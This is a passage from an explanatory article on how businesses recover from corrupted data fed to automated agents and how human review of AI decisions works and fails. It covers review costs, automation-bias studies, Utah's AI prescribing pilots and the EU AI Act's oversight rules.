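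If the shop rolls back to its February model but leaves the false March sales in the database, the next scheduled training will bring the error back. The shop should repair the tag, then correct or exclude the bad records, and only then retrain. It should test the new model on records checked against payments. The agent may also need to bid again on search terms it dropped during the fault, because retraining can't supply the missing sales data.

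The business may also be able to correct decisions it has already made. If it logged the data behind each decision, it can rerun them with accurate records and see which ones change. A lender that had used the wrong incomes for 1,000 applicants might find 40 people it should have accepted, and could offer them loans. Reversing loans it should have refused would be harder, because it has already paid out the money. The shop can cancel a mistaken stock order before delivery, but it usually can't recover money spent on clicks. Its cap on click spending should therefore be tighter than its cap on orders it can still cancel.

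## What human review can catch

A purchasing manager who remembers that a supplier raised its prices in May can question an order based on the old $4 price, even if nobody has written a rule about old prices. But human reviewers are slow and expensive, and they tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call *automation bias*. What a reviewer catches depends largely on which actions they see and what information comes with each one.

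### Four ways to involve a person

The strictest design requires a person to approve every action before it takes effect. This can prevent harm, but it delays good actions as well as bad ones. It is also impossible for a bidding agent, because each auction ends in a fraction of a second.

A business can instead let routine actions through and send only flagged ones, such as orders above $5,000, to a person. In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026), Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells software for financial decisions, describes an example from insurance. An agent extracts the details of a claim from documents, and the insurer applies its fixed rules. Routine claims then proceed automatically, while unusual ones go to a person.

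In a random audit, a person checks a sample of actions after they have taken effect. The audit comes too late to stop those actions, but it can reveal a fault that would otherwise continue.

A business can also give someone the authority to stop the whole system. This person watches totals, such as the day's spending, because each action may look fine on its own. They should be allowed to stop the system before investigating, because finding the cause can take too long, as it did at Knight Capital.

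### What a reviewer has to see

Suppose the shop's agent asks a manager to approve an order for 60 items at the old price of $4, but the supplier now charges $7. A manager who sees only the price and quantity can do no better than the language models in Besanson's ordering task, so including a few more facts in the request would help.

| Shown with the order | What the manager could notice |
|---|---|
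| Source: a price list that an employee typed in | The supplier's own system may show a different price |
| Age: the supplier last confirmed the price in March | The price may be out of date |
| History: the last two invoices were for $6 and $7 per item | The $4 price contradicts recent orders |
| Effect of an error: at $7, the best order is 30 items | The price is worth checking, because it changes the order |

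A manager who oversees the bidding agent needs facts such as last week's sales rate and the number of card payments. Without them, a doubled bid looks reasonable when the sales rate has also doubled.

Wehmeyer similarly says that reviewers should see what information an agent used, so that their review "doesn't become a rubber stamp". Wehmeyer's company sells tools for managing such decisions, but the advice is sound.

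### What review costs

Reviewing 10,000 actions a day at two minutes each takes 333 hours, a full day's work for about 42 people. Suppose 10 of those actions are faulty.

| Actions reviewed each day | Hours | Faulty actions the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 333 | 10 |
| A random 2% | 6.7 | 0.2 on average |
| 200 flagged actions, if the flags pick out 7 of the 10 faults | 6.7 | 7 |

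If a reviewer costs $30 an hour, each two-minute review costs $1. A review is worth paying for when

chance of a fault × loss from the fault × share of faults the reviewer catches > cost of the review.

If one action in 1,000 is faulty and the reviewer catches 80% of faults, the loss from a fault has to exceed $1 ÷ (0.001 × 0.8) = $1,250 for a $1 review to be worthwhile. An 80-cent click is never worth reviewing on that basis, but a large stock order may be. Unusual actions are worth reviewing at much lower values, because more of them are faulty. If 5% of unusually large orders are faulty, the break-even loss falls to $25.

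Approval in advance is most useful for actions that the business can't reverse. If a shop can cancel a mistaken order free of charge until the next morning, checking orders that evening prevents just as much loss without delaying the good ones.

Flags mostly catch the kinds of fault that someone expected. In the table, three faulty actions a day never reach the reviewer of flagged cases. They might come from the shop that enters every product cost as 80% of the price, which produces orders of ordinary size. A random 2% sample has a 6% chance of including at least one of those three on any day, but an 84% chance over 30 days. Random audits are therefore slow, but they can find a persistent fault that the flags would miss indefinitely.

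Random audits also show how many faults might remain. If an auditor finds no faults in 200 random actions, the true fault rate could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence), or 150 of 10,000 daily actions. If the auditor checks 200 actions a day for 30 days and finds no faults, the upper limit falls to 0.05%, or 5 a day.

All this assumes that the auditor recognises a fault when they see it. In 6.7 hours, an auditor can spend two minutes on each of 200 actions or 20 minutes on each of 20. Twenty minutes is long enough to telephone a supplier or find an invoice, so the auditor may well find more faults in the smaller sample when the faults don't show in the record itself.

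An audit should also include what the agent decided not to do. The health-care algorithm's error was leaving out sick patients. A doctor who reviewed only the patients it selected for extra help would have thought nearly all of them were sensible choices.

### Experiments with wrong AI advice

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from medicine, where researchers can show doctors a wrong suggestion and measure how many follow it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made the suggestions wrong for 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.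 Very experienced radiologists did so 82.3% and 45.5% of the time, respectively.

Experience helped a lot, but even the experts got most cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison probably overstates the harm somewhat, because its baseline is work with correct suggestions rather than unaided work. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which the same paper describes, inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person.

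Two 2026 studies found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and the researchers checked whether AI advice moved their estimates across a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts changed their initial judgement to match the AI's 67 times. The change was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments. The rate would be higher if it counted only the assessments in which the AI was wrong. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the experts' errors larger.

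*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial, in which the same people diagnosed lung samples both with and without an AI. The AI itself was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the researchers classed 12 of those, or one in ten, as harm from adopting a wrong AI output. The readers didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have got some of those cases wrong without the AI too. In the first half of the trial, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 2.5 times as high with the AI, so it helped far more than it harmed.

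Studies may disagree partly because they used different kinds of reviewers. A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine had online workers do tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a stranger would commit another crime. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. The few studies that found bias under such conditions found much weaker evidence of it. The mammogram experiment is an exception. A clerk who approves hundreds of routine orders a day probably has more in common with the online workers than with the experts, so a business shouldn't count on getting the experts' results.

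A person working with an AI may not do better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with an AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

### How to get better checking

Small differences in effort affect how often reviewers correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. If the shop's manager can approve an order with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the manager will probably approve too many orders.

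Another method is to ask for the reviewer's own decision first. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this reduces over-reliance on AI recommendations. The shop's manager would enter a quantity before seeing the agent's 60. This takes longer, so it suits large orders and audits better than routine approvals. It also won't help if the manager works from the same $4 price.

Explanations help reviewers in some cases but not others. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also covers, clinicians made less accurate diagnoses when shown systematically biased AI recommendations, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. A link to the supplier's latest invoice would meet that condition, but a paragraph on why 60 items is the best order would not,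 because an agent using an incorrect price of $4 can still argue logically for the wrong quantity.

Flags can also distract reviewers from unflagged items. Researchers distinguish errors of *commission*, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of *omission*, in which they miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. A manager who knows the software highlights unusual orders may look less carefully at the rest. But too many false alarms lead people to ignore the software.

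Wehmeyer recommends tracking the override rate, or how often people correct an agent. Patterns in the corrections can show which cases the agent gets wrong. But the rate is a poor measure of whether reviewers are paying attention. If 10 of 10,000 actions are faulty, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of the actions, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it approves 100%.

The shop can measure the manager's attention by planting faults. Suppose it adds 20 orders with wrong prices to the manager's queue over a month, and sets the software to cancel any that the manager approves. If the manager rejects 15 of them, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 90%. The planted faults should resemble real ones, since a manager who spots a price of $4,000 may still miss an outdated price of $4.

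### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

A business can start with close review and relax it as an agent proves reliable. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state approved a Nolla Health system that writes first-time acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments, and it doesn't offer oral medicines or treat severe acne. *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's description of the stages.

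| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives different intervals, with daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. The one-year pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

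To move to the next stage, the system must reach 95% agreement with physicians, cause no serious adverse events, and get the state's written approval. These conditions are useful, but 100 patients is a small test. If physicians would disagree with 8% of the system's prescriptions in the long run, it would still have about an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement on the first 100. And if none of those patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which may be acceptable for acne creams but not for heart medicines.

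Agreement is also a proxy for correct treatment. The physicians see the system's prescription when they review it, so automation bias could raise the agreement rate. If a patient forgets to mention an allergy, the system and the physicians may all agree on the wrong cream. Reviewing every side effect in the third stage should catch some of these cases, because it adds information that was missing from the original form.

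A related Utah pilot, run by Legion, sets stricter conditions for renewing psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician reviews the first 250 requests in advance, and the AI's decisions must match the physician's in more than 98% of cases. Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the required agreement rate is 99%. After that, a random sample is reviewed each month. At every stage, the system must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or pregnancy, or if the patient asks.

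Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned in a letter to the state that human review in pilots of this kind becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The sampling arithmetic supports this concern. If a system issued two faulty prescriptions among 1,000 in a month, a 10% sample would miss both 81% of the time.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) went further in an April letter, calling for the immediate suspension of an earlier pilot in which the company Doctronic renews nearly 200 common medicines. It warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). An old prescription, like the shop's old price, can pass review because nothing in it shows that the facts have changed.

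### When oversight rules give false comfort

Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. People often can't do the required checking, yet the rules make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and allow vendors and agencies to "shirk accountability for algorithmic harms". For example, if a loan officer has two minutes to approve a decision based on a false income record, the bank can blame the officer for a mistake that nobody in that position could have found. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that Green made a similar point about tight schedules and heavy caseloads.

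Green proposes that each agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt it.

The best reply is that some human review works, and a rule can require proof that it does. In the lung trial, wrong AI outputs seldom led readers into new errors, and readers were much more accurate overall with the AI. A rule can also keep responsibility with the company. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its system and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

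This reply answers the claim about accountability better than the claim about ability. The lung trial involved skilled people doing their usual work, and Utah's targets measure agreement, not how many errors the physicians catch. Green's proposal already allows for oversight that is supported by evidence, so the two positions are close. Both count against a rule that requires only that a person approve each decision.

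### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules on data and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles are directly relevant to corrupted inputs.

Article 10 requires the data used to train and test a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also check the data for biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. Under Article 15, the developer of a system that keeps learning after its release must reduce the risk that biased outputs will corrupt later inputs. The article also requires systems to withstand errors and faults as far as possible, for example through backups.

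Article 14 requires developers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and the article mentions automation bias. But it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so Green's objection applies too.

None of these articles would require a lender to check that an applicant's income record is up to date. Article 26 comes closer. It requires a business that uses a high-risk system to ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, but not that the data is correct.

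The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes assessing people's creditworthiness, setting prices for life and health insurance, and selecting job applicants. It doesn't include ordinary advertising, retail pricing or stock orders, so these duties wouldn't apply to the shop's bidding and purchasing agents. They could apply to an agent that places targeted job advertisements, because that use is also on the list. AI can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product.

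The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed them, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The rules for uses in Annex III will apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028.

The delay happened partly because technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says the EU has only bought time. A lender preparing for December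 2027 still has little official guidance on how free of errors its data must be.
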